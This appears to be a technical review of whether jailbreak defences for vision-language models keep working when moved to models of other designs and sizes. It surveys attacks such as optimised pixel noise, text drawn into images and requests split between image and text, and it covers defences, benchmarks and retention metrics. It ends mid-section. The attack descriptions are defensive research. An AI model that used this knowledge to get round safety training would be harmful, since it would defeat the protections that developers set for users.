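# Transfer of jailbreak defences between vision-language models of different design and size

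## How vision-language models are built, attacked and defended

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak defence is anything added around the model, or changed inside it, to prevent this.

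Researchers usually develop and tune a defence on one or two open models, then describe it as working on any model. The model they tuned it on is the source model, and the model it must protect next is the target model. The two may differ in how they process images, their language model, training history and size. Whether the defence still works on the target model depends largely on what it uses from the model it protects.

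### The three parts of a model

Most open vision-language models combine a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, the layout that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The vision encoder divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. The connector converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words, called visual tokens. The language model processes the visual tokens and the user's text as one sequence. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, and from the final hidden state it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It adds one token to the answer and repeats until the answer is complete.

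In *BlueSuffix*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested a defence on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, three models from 2023 that they describe as commonly used. The table compares these with Qwen3-VL, a family from late 2025.

| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model | Parts that image training changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Two-layer network | Vicuna, 7B or 13B parameters | Connector and language model |
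| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Q-Former, then one linear layer | Vicuna | The linear layer |
| InstructBLIP | ViT-g/14 | Q-Former that also receives the instruction, then one linear layer | Vicuna or FlanT5, 3B to 13B | The Q-Former |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP-2, about 300M or 400M | Two-layer network, with extra links into early language-model layers | Qwen3, 2B to 235B | All parts |

LLaVA-1.5 has the simplest connector, which keeps one token for each image patch. According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the model's encoder produces 1,024 numbers for each patch, and the connector turns them into 4,096, the width of the 7B language model.

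MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use a Q-Former, which comes from *BLIP-2* (2023). A Q-Former is a small network with a fixed number of learned query vectors that gather information from the image features. The language model receives only the outputs of those queries, a short summary of fixed length, instead of the patches. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained only a single linear layer after the Q-Former, so its language model is still the original text model. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained the Q-Former itself and gave it the user's instruction along with the image, so the same picture produces different visual tokens when the question changes. In LLaVA-1.5 the text has no effect on the visual tokens, so a defence tuned on that model has not been tuned on visual tokens that change with the question.

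In Qwen3-VL, image information enters the language model at several depths. Qwen (2025), the model team at Alibaba, built a connector that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token. Other connectors take features from three levels of the vision encoder and add them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. The team first trained the connector alone, then trained all parts together on about 2.1 trillion tokens, so the language model's weights differ from those of the text model it started from.

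Models in the same family can have different parts. A model family is a developer's line of models with a common design and training recipe, often in several sizes. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one frozen vision encoder of 417 million parameters that the 4B, 12B and 27B models share. They also use the same kind of connector, which averages 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 and passes them through a linear layer (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In the next generation, the two smallest models have an encoder of 150 million parameters and the 26B and 31B models have one of 550 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The 12B model has no vision encoder, only a single matrix that projects raw image patches into the language model, so it cannot be defended by replacing its encoder with one that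 is more resistant to attack.

The language models vary as well. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper on retrieval, lists three Qwen models labelled 2B. Qwen2-VL has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. Qwen3-VL also has 28 layers, but its hidden states have 2,048 numbers. Qwen3.5 has hidden states of 2,048 numbers too, but only 24 layers, 18 of which use a different form of attention. A vector learned from Qwen2-VL is the wrong length for the other two models. A vector learned from Qwen3-VL would be the right length for Qwen3.5, which is arguably worse, because nothing would show that the layers no longer correspond.

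Models built from the same components can still behave differently if they were trained differently. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes most of LLaVA's behaviour with images to its instruction training and little to its architecture. Qwen reports that it trained Qwen3.5 on image and text tokens together ("early fusion"), rather than adding vision to a finished text model.

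### Why safety training on text misses images

Adding vision to a finished text model weakens its safety. The language model has already learned to refuse harmful requests, and the image training that follows contains few harmful examples, so nearly all of the combined model's refusals come from text training. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) write that developers still usually do safety training on text.

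In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this protection carries over to images. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and used a model to caption each one with text that had the same meaning. They then instructed three vision-language models to describe the harmful content and used another model to judge whether each had avoided a harmful answer.

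LLaVA-1.6 defended itself in 51.94% of cases when given captions about guns, almost the same rate as its underlying language model (52.46%), but in only 1.95% when given the images. The rate fell from 86.90% to 5.72% for Qwen-VL-Chat and from 39.27% to 0.75% for InstructBLIP. No model exceeded 5.72% on images in any of the seven categories. This is strong evidence that the models defend themselves less well against images than against text. However, describing a photograph of a knife or a cigarette does little harm, so the rates give little indication of how often the models would give dangerous instructions.

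To find the cause, Xu and colleagues looked for the layer where refusal begins. They applied the language model's output step to the hidden state at each layer *j*, which gives a provisional probability P_j(x) for each next token x. They then computed the change from the layer before:

D_j(x) = log [ P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x) ]

Xu and colleagues took refusal to begin at the first layer where "sorry" or a similar word shows the largest rise of any token. Blocking attention to the harmful words around those layers disrupted text refusals more than blocking it elsewhere. At the same layers, the hidden states of images and their captions were much less similar than CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, rated them. They concluded that image content does not reach the layers responsible for refusal in a form that can trigger a refusal.

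The comparison with CLIP is the weaker part of this argument, because similarity scores from two different models do not share a scale. Further support comes from an experiment in which the researchers added the caption's average hidden state to the hidden states of the image. Refusals rose, especially at the layers they had identified. Some rise was to be expected, since this in effect reintroduces the harmful text, but that does not easily explain why the effect depended on the layer. The researchers also retrained a LLaVA-style model to bring image and caption hidden states closer together, without safety training on images. Its defence succeeded on 30.83% of gun images, a large gain but still well below the rate for text.

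The models' unequal starting points are the most important consideration when transferring a defence. A defence that relies on the target model's text refusals should have more refusal behaviour to draw on in Qwen-VL-Chat than in InstructBLIP, regardless of what happens to the images.

### Kinds of attack

Tests of defences often use three kinds of attack and usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a harmful answer according to a stated judge. Jia and colleagues use a fairly strict judge, under which an answer counts only if it is harmful, addresses the request and contains a reasonable amount of detail.

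Optimised pixel noise is a set of changes to an image that an attacker calculates from a model's internals to make a harmful answer more likely. The attacker needs full access to a model, though not always the one under attack. Attackers may calculate the noise on several models at once so that it also works on others. Jia and colleagues ran five such attacks on MiniGPT-4, some of which also altered the text, with success rates from 15.40% to 62.93%.

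Other attackers put text in an image. The model can read the words but is less likely to refuse them, because it learned to refuse from ordinary text. The attack requires no access to the model's internals. FigStep, the best-known example, succeeded in 30.93% of attempts on Qwen3-VL, 28.33% on Gemma 3 and 4.20% on GPT-5.

An attacker can also split a harmful request between image and text so that each looks harmless alone. One such attack, HIMRD, succeeded in 7.53% of attempts on Qwen3-VL and 44.33% on Gemma 3. These rates differ almost sixfold, although the two models were nearly equal against drawn text, so a fair test of a transferred defence has to use each target model's undefended rate as its baseline.

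A low attack success rate can reflect a model's limited ability rather than its safety. MML, which disguises a request so that the model must first decode it, succeeded in 54.73% of attempts on Gemma 3 but only 0.33% on DeepSeek-VL2. On a five-point scale for how well the answer addressed the request, DeepSeek-VL2 averaged 1.19, compared with 2.27 for Claude Sonnet 4, which also resisted most of these attempts. DeepSeek-VL2 probably failed to decode the request, so a more capable successor might decode it and comply.

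### Where a defence can sit

Zhao and colleagues divide defences into white-box defences, which change the model's parameters, and black-box defences, which work on its inputs and outputs. Jia and colleagues draw a similar line between on-model and off-model defences. Neither division is fine enough to predict what will happen on a new model. It is more useful to order defences by what they need from the target:

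1. Some need nothing. A guard model, for example, is a separate model that classifies an input or an answer as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard are of this type.
2. Some need the target to obey instructions. A safety prompt is ordinary-language text added to the input that tells the target to check for harm and refuse, as in AdaShield-S.
3. Some need the target's own judgement of harm. ECSO has the target review its own answer and, if it finds harm, answer again from text alone. JailGuard submits altered copies of an input and looks for disagreement among the answers.
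4. Some need next-token probabilities. CoCa runs the target with and without a written safety principle and uses the difference between the two sets of scores to adjust each token of the answer.
5. Some need hidden states. HiddenDetect scores an input by the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, between the target's hidden states and a stored vector that represents refusal.
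6. Some need the weights. VLGuard is a set of safe and unsafe image-and-text examples on which the defender trains the target further.

The later sections broadly follow this order, because each step makes a defence depend on something else that may differ in the next model. The order doesn't reflect how well the defences work. On LLaVA-1.5, Jia and colleagues found that VLGuard training cut HIMRD's success rate from about 20% to 1.20%, and CoCa cut it to 0.33%. Llama Guard 4 needs nothing from the target model, so it is easy to install anywhere, but on GPT-4o it barely affected MML, which succeeded in 56.60% of attempts without it and 55.67% with it.

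A black-box defence does not need the target model's weights, but it may still depend on how the target behaves. Zhao and colleagues point out that the performance of JailGuard, a black-box defence, depends heavily on the target's existing safety training. If the target answers every altered copy of a harmful request, JailGuard has no disagreement between responses to detect.

BlueSuffix may not transfer fully to new models, although Zhao and colleagues present it as black-box and model-agnostic. Two of its three components fit that description because they work outside the target model, one cleaning the image and the other rewriting the text. The third is a small language model that writes a protective suffix for each request. To train it, the researchers sent its suffixes to a vision-language model, had a judge score each answer as harmless (1) or harmful (0), and rewarded the suffixes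 that led to harmless answers. This training does not use or change the vision-language model's weights, but it favours suffixes that worked on that model, and these may work less well on another. The same doubt applies to UniGuard, which adds optimised noise to the image and a suffix to the text.

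## Deciding what counts as transfer and testing for it

Papers call a defence "model-agnostic" or "universal" in at least three situations, which differ in how much work the defender must redo on the target model.

| Claim | What the defender keeps | What the defender redoes on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged transfer | Everything, including learned parts and the decision threshold | Nothing |
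| Threshold-only transfer | Everything except the threshold, the score above which the defence flags an input | Resets the threshold on data from the target |
| Refitting | The method | Trains the learned parts again, and usually sets a new threshold |

With unchanged transfer, a defender can install a finished defence without collecting any data on the target. Threshold-only transfer requires running a set of labelled harmful and harmless inputs through the target. Refitting requires training data and computing time, and success on one model does not guarantee that the method will work on the next.

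When a defence is reported to work on five models, the researchers have often refitted it for each one. Such a result shows that the method works on several models, but not that a defence fitted to one model will work on another. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, studied defences that subtract a stored vector from a model's hidden states. They computed one such vector, the average change that a harmless image causes, separately for each combination of model and layer. It restored more refusals than a random vector in 13 of 15 combinations across five models. When they moved vectors between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, the only two of the models whose hidden states have the same length, the vectors restored essentially no refusals either way.

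Other papers leave unclear what kind of transfer they claim. *DefenSee* (2025) describes its defence as "training-free and model-agnostic", but, as with JailGuard, such a defence can still depend on the target's behaviour. *SmoothGuard* (2025) calls its method a "universal defense" after tests that focused on two models. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports attack success rates below 15% on Qwen2.5-VL and concludes that its detector's signal is "robust to the underlying model architecture". This result is evidence of unchanged transfer only if the detector's learned parts and threshold stayed the same across models.

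### Measuring how much protection carries over

Let *a* be the attack success rate without the defence and *d* the rate with it. The relative reduction is

r = (a − d) / a

and retention is the target's relative reduction divided by the source's:

retention = r_target / r_source

Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate on its source model from 60% to 12%, a relative reduction of 48/60 = 0.80. On the target it lowers the rate from 40% to 24%, a relative reduction of 16/40 = 0.40. Retention is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, so the defence has kept half its effect. Comparing only the defended rates can mislead. If the target's rate had fallen from 15% to 12%, it would match the source's defended rate, but retention would be only 0.25.

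Retention can be low because the finished defence did not carry over, or because the method cannot protect this target well even when refitted. A tester can distinguish the two by refitting the defence on the target and comparing it with the transferred version. Yin and colleagues did this by subtracting the refusals that a transferred vector restored from those that the target's own vector restored. The loss was 0.65 on Pixtral-12B and only 0.05 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, although transfer had failed on both. They point out that LLaVA's own vector restored few refusals, so even a failed transfer produced only a small loss. Retention has a similar weakness when the source's reduction is small, because its denominator is then close to zero.

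Retention is also unreliable when the target's undefended attack success rate is near zero. Suppose 4 of 200 attacks succeed on the undefended target and 2 succeed with the defence, a relative reduction of 0.50. The reduction would be 0.25 with 3 successes and 0.75 with 1. Relative to the source's reduction of 0.80, a difference of two answers would move retention from 0.31 to 0.94. If no attack succeeds on the undefended target, retention is undefined.

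In *SmoothGuard*, the attack success rate without the defence averaged 41.38% on LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 3.45% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it was zero in two of seven categories of harm. That left the defence very little to reduce on Qwen. Yet other attacks work well on the same Qwen model. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* reports a 97.5% success rate for an optimised attack called UMK, and *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful requests presented in different ways, reports an average of 59.48%.

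A near-zero attack success rate is often a reason to look for a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B gave harmful answers to 0.07% of requests framed as instructions to a system with a special role, but to 88.42% of the same requests framed as fiction. If no available attack succeeds often on the target model, it is better to report the raw counts than a retention figure.

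### Attack images made for a different model

A tester who optimises attack images on the source model and reuses them on the target may be testing the defence against images that would have failed without it. The main evidence is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 40 open models. The researchers adjusted an image's pixels to make harmful answers more likely, first attacking 30 models one at a time and then three groups of eight. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

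The images always worked on the models the researchers had attacked but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Transfer was partial between models that started with identical parts and differed only in some extra training data. Scores on the new models rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Images did not transfer at all from a model whose connector and language model were trained together to one whose connector was trained first. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how image information enters the language model matters. They achieved strong transfer only by attacking eight near-copies of the target, and do not claim that transferable images are impossible. Researchers have since reported more transferable images, for example in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks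 on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Measuring the target's undefended rate reveals some of these failed attacks, but not all, because any image makes some models less likely to refuse. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 200 harmful requests on six models. On LLaVA-1.5, 29% succeeded as text alone and 59% succeeded with a blank image. With images optimised on other models, mainly versions of MiniGPT-4, between 48.5% and 58.5% succeeded, no more than with the blank image. A defence that perfectly removed the noise from these images would barely change the success rate, and one that blocked the images would get credit for stopping noise that had no effect.

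However, images optimised on one model can work on another. Attacks on InstructBLIP succeeded 10.5% of the time with a blank image and between 38% and 47.5% of the time with images optimised on MiniGPT-4. This may be because both models use a Q-Former and a similar vision encoder, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared encoder alone was not enough. It is safest to optimise new images on each target and include a blank image as a control. A stricter test would also let the attacker optimise against the defence, which Yin and colleagues did not attempt.

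### Judges, attempts and sampling settings

Two papers can report very different success rates for the same behaviour because they use different judges. Weng and colleagues measured a success rate of 85.5% for the text-in-image attack FigStep on Qwen-VL with GPT-4 as the judge, and 42% with a classifier from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They suspect that GPT-4 counted answers as successes when they described the harmful text without carrying out the request.

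The gap between scoring methods can be far wider. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three text-only models. The measured success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a Qwen3 model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

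Using one judge throughout is necessary, but its errors can still distort the comparison. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a judge's false positives directly inflate the attack success rate. They also make a good defence look worse. Suppose a defence lowers the true rate from 40% to 4%, a relative reduction of 0.90, and the judge wrongly counts one failed attack in ten as a success. The measured rates would be 46% and 13.6%, a relative reduction of 0.70. If the judge makes more of these errors on the target model than on the source model, measured retention will fall even if the defence protects both equally well.

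Yin and colleagues checked their results with two methods of scoring refusals. Their vector raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points when they searched for refusal phrases, but by only 8 when a language model judged the answers. The language model also counted softer refusals, so it found far more refusals before they added the defence. The vector outperformed a random one under both methods, so the choice of scoring method mainly changed the apparent size of the effect.

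The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, or about 60% for 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. Under the stricter judge, none succeeded when sent once, but half produced at least one harmful answer when sent 100 times at a common default setting for randomness. A retention figure therefore cannot combine a source result from one attempt with a target result from the best of several.

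### Excessive refusal and missing baselines

A defence that blocks every input reduces the attack success rate to zero on every model, so its retention looks perfect. The test must therefore also measure how the defence affects harmless inputs, separately for each target model.

Weng and colleagues measured the effect of defences on usefulness with MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images, with answers scored from 0 to 1. JailGuard barely changed LLaVA-1.6's score (0.305 to 0.298), but cut Qwen-VL's from 0.492 to 0.246 and that of the 7B MiniGPT-4 from 0.227 to 0.044. AdaShield-A, which adds an automatically written safety prompt, raised LLaVA-1.6's score to 0.372 but halved LLaVA-1.5's, from 0.306 to 0.152. Weng and colleagues describe its effect on usefulness as minimal to positive, which does not fit the LLaVA-1.5 result. These results show that a defence that barely reduces usefulness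 on the source model can still reduce it sharply on the target.

A usefulness score can fall because the defence blocks harmless questions or because the model answers them less well, so it can't replace a false positive rate. A defender would fix these two problems differently. Harmless test inputs should include some that resemble attacks, such as a photograph of a kitchen knife or a screenshot full of instructions, because ordinary questions are easier for a detector to recognise as harmless.

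Like DeepSeek-VL2, the 7B MiniGPT-4 probably resisted one attack, FigStep, by misunderstanding it. The attack succeeded in only 6% of attempts, and the model often mistook the task for a request to generate an image. Wang and colleagues had their judge flag such misunderstandings separately. It flagged 4.14% of answers when the instruction was in an image and 0.37% when the instruction was in text. Other benchmarks could add this check with little extra work.

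Papers often omit simple baselines. For a defence against pixel noise, an obvious baseline is blurring or compressing the image, which disturbs fine patterns and needs no access to the target model. If blurring protects the target as well as the transferred defence does, the defence's learned parts have added no protection.

Yin and colleagues compared the computed vector with two baselines, a random vector of the same size and a plain instruction to ignore the image. At the middle layer they tested in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the random vector left the refusal rate at 15.9%, the same as with no defence, while the computed vector raised it to 61.9%. Not just any disturbance of that size, then, restores refusals. On Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction gave the best results at all three layers tested, with no measured loss on ordinary questions. It had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so even a simple baseline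 needs to be tested again on each model.

### How many attacks and harmless inputs a test needs

Many published tests use 200 attacks or fewer for each model. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* attacks, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.25 and n = 200, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1875/200) = 0.06, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 19% and 31%. Retention is less certain because it combines four measured rates. In the invented example above, with 200 attacks behind each rate, a retention of 0.50 has an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Such a test shows that the defence lost some of its effect, but it can't distinguish a loss of one third from a loss of two thirds.

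Small samples also make individual results uncertain. Weng and colleagues found that AdaShield-S, a fixed safety prompt, raised the success rate of one attack on Qwen-VL from 11% to 16%, or from 22 to 32 successes in 200 requests. If the two runs are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 7 points, so the 5-point increase may be due to chance. Yin and colleagues had only 47 to 65 attacks for each combination of model and layer, so many of their margins of error are about 12 points.

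Measuring false positives takes larger samples because an acceptable rate is much lower. Suppose a defender wants to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If it were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* harmless inputs would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at n ≈ 2,995. The defender therefore needs about 3,000 harmless inputs without an error to show this with 95% confidence, or about 4,700 if there is a single error.

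Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested *SALLIE*, a detector that reads hidden states, on about 1,000 harmless inputs. Even if it had flagged none of them, a set of that size could only show that the false positive rate was below about 0.3%. The harmless inputs also need to resemble the traffic that the target model will receive. Azov and colleagues set their thresholds on more than 15,000 other harmless inputs so that the false positive rate would not exceed 0.1%, but on the test data the rate for text inputs to Gemma 3 was 6%.

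### What a sound test contains

A sound test is a grid with source models as rows and target models as columns. *HalluProbe* (2026) uses this layout for a related problem, detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. The researchers set a detection threshold on each model in turn and applied it to the others, and found that accuracy changed only marginally. For jailbreak defences, the grid should contain the following:

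- **Models:** At least two sources, and targets that differ from them in known ways, such as a different size in the same family or a different vision encoder.
- **Versions of the defence:** Results for each target with no defence, the unchanged defence, a reset threshold, a refitted defence and a simple baseline.
- **Attacks:** Optimised noise, text in images and requests split between image and text, with the noise optimised again for each target and a blank image as a control.
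- **Harmless data:** Several thousand inputs, including some that resemble attacks, kept separate from the data used to set thresholds.
- **Scoring:** The same judge, number of attempts and sampling settings throughout, with raw counts for every result.

Of the two benchmarks, MMJ-Bench comes closer to testing transfer. It runs six attacks and four defences on six models from four families, and measures usefulness on each. But it has no source rows, so it cannot separate unchanged transfer from refitting. Its strongest defence was VLGuard training, which Weng and colleagues applied separately to four of the models. This reduced the success rate of every attack to zero on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, but reduced FigStep's on Qwen-VL only from 42% to 33%. With LLaVA-1.5 as the reference, that is a retention of 0.21, so a defence can transfer poorly even when it is refitted to the new model. MMJ-Bench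 is also limited by its borrowed attack images, its lack of a false positive rate, and its models, which are several generations old.

MMJailBench is larger and more recent, but it tests no defences and so gives only undefended success rates. Wang and colleagues combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them, five kinds of image and two ways of delivering the instruction, in text or inside the image. This gave 16,320 attacks for each of 16 models, and GPT-5 scored all the results. Average success rates ranged from 2.17% on GPT-5 to 78.38% on GLM-4.6V. These averages are less precise than the number of attacks suggests, because the attacks are variations on the same 272 requests and their results are not independent. The benchmark also contains neither optimised noise nor harmless inputs. A tester could use it to choose targets on which attacks succeed often enough for retention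 to be meaningful, but would have to add the rest of the grid.

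## Moving optimised image noise and learned suffixes

*UNIGUARD* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) searched for its image noise and text suffix on LLaVA-1.5, then applied them to MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, Gemini Pro and a version of GPT-4. It did not repeat the search for these models, so the experiment tests whether the noise and suffix transfer unchanged.

### How UniGuard finds its noise and suffix

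Oh and colleagues reversed the aim of a pixel-noise attack and looked for noise that makes harmful sentences less likely when added to an attack image:

v_sg = argmin Σ_i log p(c_i | x_sys, v_adv + v_noi), with every entry of v_noi between −ε and ε

Here v_adv is the attack image, v_noi is the noise under adjustment, x_sys is the model's system prompt and the c_i are harmful sentences. The researchers took 574 of these from AdvBench, a public collection. They set ε to 64/255, so the noise can change each colour value by up to about a quarter of its range.

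The search uses projected gradient descent. Each step computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the sum, moves the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Oh and colleagues ran the search for 5,000 epochs on one attack image, then added the resulting noise to every image the model received, including harmless ones.

Text can't change in small steps, so the search for a suffix starts from 16 random tokens and swaps whole tokens. For each position, it uses the gradient to estimate which tokens in the vocabulary would most reduce the probability of the harmful sentences, tries the 100 best candidates and keeps the most effective one. The researchers made 100 passes over the suffix. The resulting suffix contains special characters and does not read as English.

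Oh and colleagues also wrote a sentence by hand as an alternative to the learned suffix: "DO NOT include harmful content in your response". They tested each version together with the image noise.

### Results on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP

Each test paired an attack image with a text from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations. The Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the answers for toxicity, threats, profanity, sexual content and attacks on identity. An attack counted as successful if any rating exceeded 0.5. The results therefore concern offensive language and provide little evidence about requests for dangerous instructions.

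The attacker may give pixels any value in the unconstrained attack, but in the constrained attack starts from a photograph and may change each value by at most 64/255. The table gives attack success rates, with retention calculated against LLaVA-1.5.

| Attack and model | No defence | Noise and learned suffix | Noise and written sentence | Retention, learned suffix | Retention, written sentence |
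|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, LLaVA-1.5 | 81.61% | 25.17% | 25.69% | source | source |
| Unconstrained, MiniGPT-4 | 37.20% | 24.98% | 25.88% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Unconstrained, InstructBLIP | 59.80% | 59.35% | 43.79% | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Constrained, LLaVA-1.5 | 73.73% | 19.95% | 21.52% | source | source |
| Constrained, MiniGPT-4 | 41.77% | 25.94% | 21.02% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Constrained, InstructBLIP | 58.47% | 52.34% | 41.03% | 0.14 | 0.42 |

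On LLaVA-1.5, the versions with the learned suffix and the written sentence performed almost equally. On InstructBLIP, the learned suffix gave almost no protection against the unconstrained attack, while the written sentence lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the spacing of the reported percentages suggests about 1,200 prompts per test, which gives a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Both versions include the same image noise, so the gap must come from the text.

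Without the image noise, the learned suffix lowered the unconstrained success rate on LLaVA-1.5, the source model, to 56.21%, while the written sentence lowered it only to 67.36%. The learned suffix was therefore 11 points better than the written sentence on the source model, but it was worse on InstructBLIP. Oh and colleagues did not test the noise and the suffix separately on the other models, so their results don't show how much the noise protected those models, if at all.

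The UniGuard paper reports that its defence had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences on every model, but on InstructBLIP this holds only for the version with the written sentence. SmoothLLM, which makes randomly altered copies of the text and combines the answers, did slightly better than the learned suffix against the unconstrained attack (59.26%) and clearly better against the constrained one (49.72%).

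Oh and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring the noise and suffix to each model could improve protection but would take more computation. They did not try this, so it is unclear whether a suffix refitted to InstructBLIP would have protected it better.

They also measured usefulness only on LLaVA-1.5. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8% with the learned suffix and to 77.2% with the written sentence. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger drop in usefulness on the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, where UniGuard lowered the MM-Vet score from 39.24 to 29.87.

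### Blurring, compression and diffusion cleaning

Image cleaning needs no search on any model, so one might expect it to transfer better than optimised noise. Oh and colleagues tested three kinds. One averages each pixel with its neighbours in a three-by-three square, and another compresses the image heavily. DiffPure, a diffusion cleaner, first adds random noise to the image over many steps:

x_s = √α_s · x_{s−1} + √(1 − α_s) · ε_s

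Here x_s is the image after step *s*, ε_s is fresh random noise and α_s controls how much of it is added. A separate network then removes the noise step by step. This should remove the attacker's pattern along with the added noise, while keeping the main content of the image.

| Unconstrained attack | No defence | Blur | Compression | Diffusion cleaning | SmoothLLM (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
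| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.61% | 39.03% | 37.70% | 40.42% | 77.86% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.20% | 38.92% | 35.21% | 41.32% | 28.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 59.80% | 69.31% | 69.22% | 68.31% | 59.26% |

On LLaVA-1.5, attacks still succeeded 38.78% of the time with UniGuard's noise and no added text. Blurring did as well and compression did slightly better, so these results give no reason to prefer optimised noise, even on the model used to optimise it. Oh and colleagues did not combine blurring with the written sentence, which would have been the most informative simple baseline.

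Cleaning halved the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 but made little difference on MiniGPT-4. On InstructBLIP, all three kinds of cleaning raised the rate by 8.5 to 9.5 percentage points. Against the constrained attack, they lowered InstructBLIP's rate by less than 3 points.

One possible explanation is that the attack images had little effect on some of these models. Oh and colleagues do not say which model they optimised the images on, or whether they made new ones for each target. In earlier tests of the same attack, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP gave toxic answers to about 35% of such prompts with an ordinary picture, and to more than 60% with a picture optimised on the model itself. MiniGPT-4's undefended rate in Oh and colleagues' tests was 37.20%, close to the rate for an ordinary picture. The text prompts therefore probably caused most of its toxic answers, which would also explain why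 SmoothLLM helped on MiniGPT-4 but hardly at all on LLaVA-1.5.

If so, MiniGPT-4's retention of about one half is weak evidence about the image noise, because the noise had hardly any image attack to counter. InstructBLIP's result is harder to explain. Its undefended rate of 59.80% suggests that the images did work, yet cleaning them increased the toxic answers. A blank-image control on each model would have helped to settle the matter.

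Zhao and colleagues found more consistent results when they tested diffusion cleaning as a baseline for BlueSuffix. Cleaning lowered the success rate of ImgJP, an optimised-noise attack, from 75% to 45% on LLaVA-1.5, from 66% to 41% on MiniGPT-4 and from 45% to 32% on InstructBLIP. It made a difference of at most 2 points on any of the three models against GCG, which changes only the text and so gives cleaning nothing to remove. Cleaning therefore seems to carry over between models when the harm comes from pixel noise.

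The effect of diffusion cleaning on ordinary use is less certain. In Oh and colleagues' test, it cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on A-OKVQA from 82.0% to 41.2%, while blurring cut it only to 80.1%. Zhao and colleagues recorded a loss of less than 3 points from diffusion cleaning, but they used general text instructions, each paired with a harmless image. A model can often follow such an instruction without a clear image.

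### GPT-4 and Gemini

There is less evidence from closed models. In *UNIGUARD* (2024), Oh and colleagues report that a content filter stopped about 30% of the attack prompts sent to GPT-4V, and that only 10% of the rest succeeded. About 7% of all prompts therefore succeeded, which leaves little for a defence to reduce. A revised version of the paper gives the same figures for GPT-4o, so it is unclear which model they tested.

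They switched off Gemini Pro's safety filter, and attacks then succeeded more often. They call the improvement from the noise and written sentence "remarkable", but show both closed models' attack success rates with the defence only in a bar chart without numbers. They didn't test the written sentence alone or any other defence on these models. The sentence may account for the whole improvement, because GPT and Gemini models can follow an instruction not to include harmful content.

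### Why a written sentence may transfer better

The likely cause lies in how the search obtains its gradients, although no experiment on UniGuard has tested this directly. In a model with vision encoder *E* and connector *C*, an image *v* becomes the visual tokens z = C(E(v)). The gradient that guides the image noise is

∇_v log p = J_Eᵀ J_Cᵀ ∇_z log p

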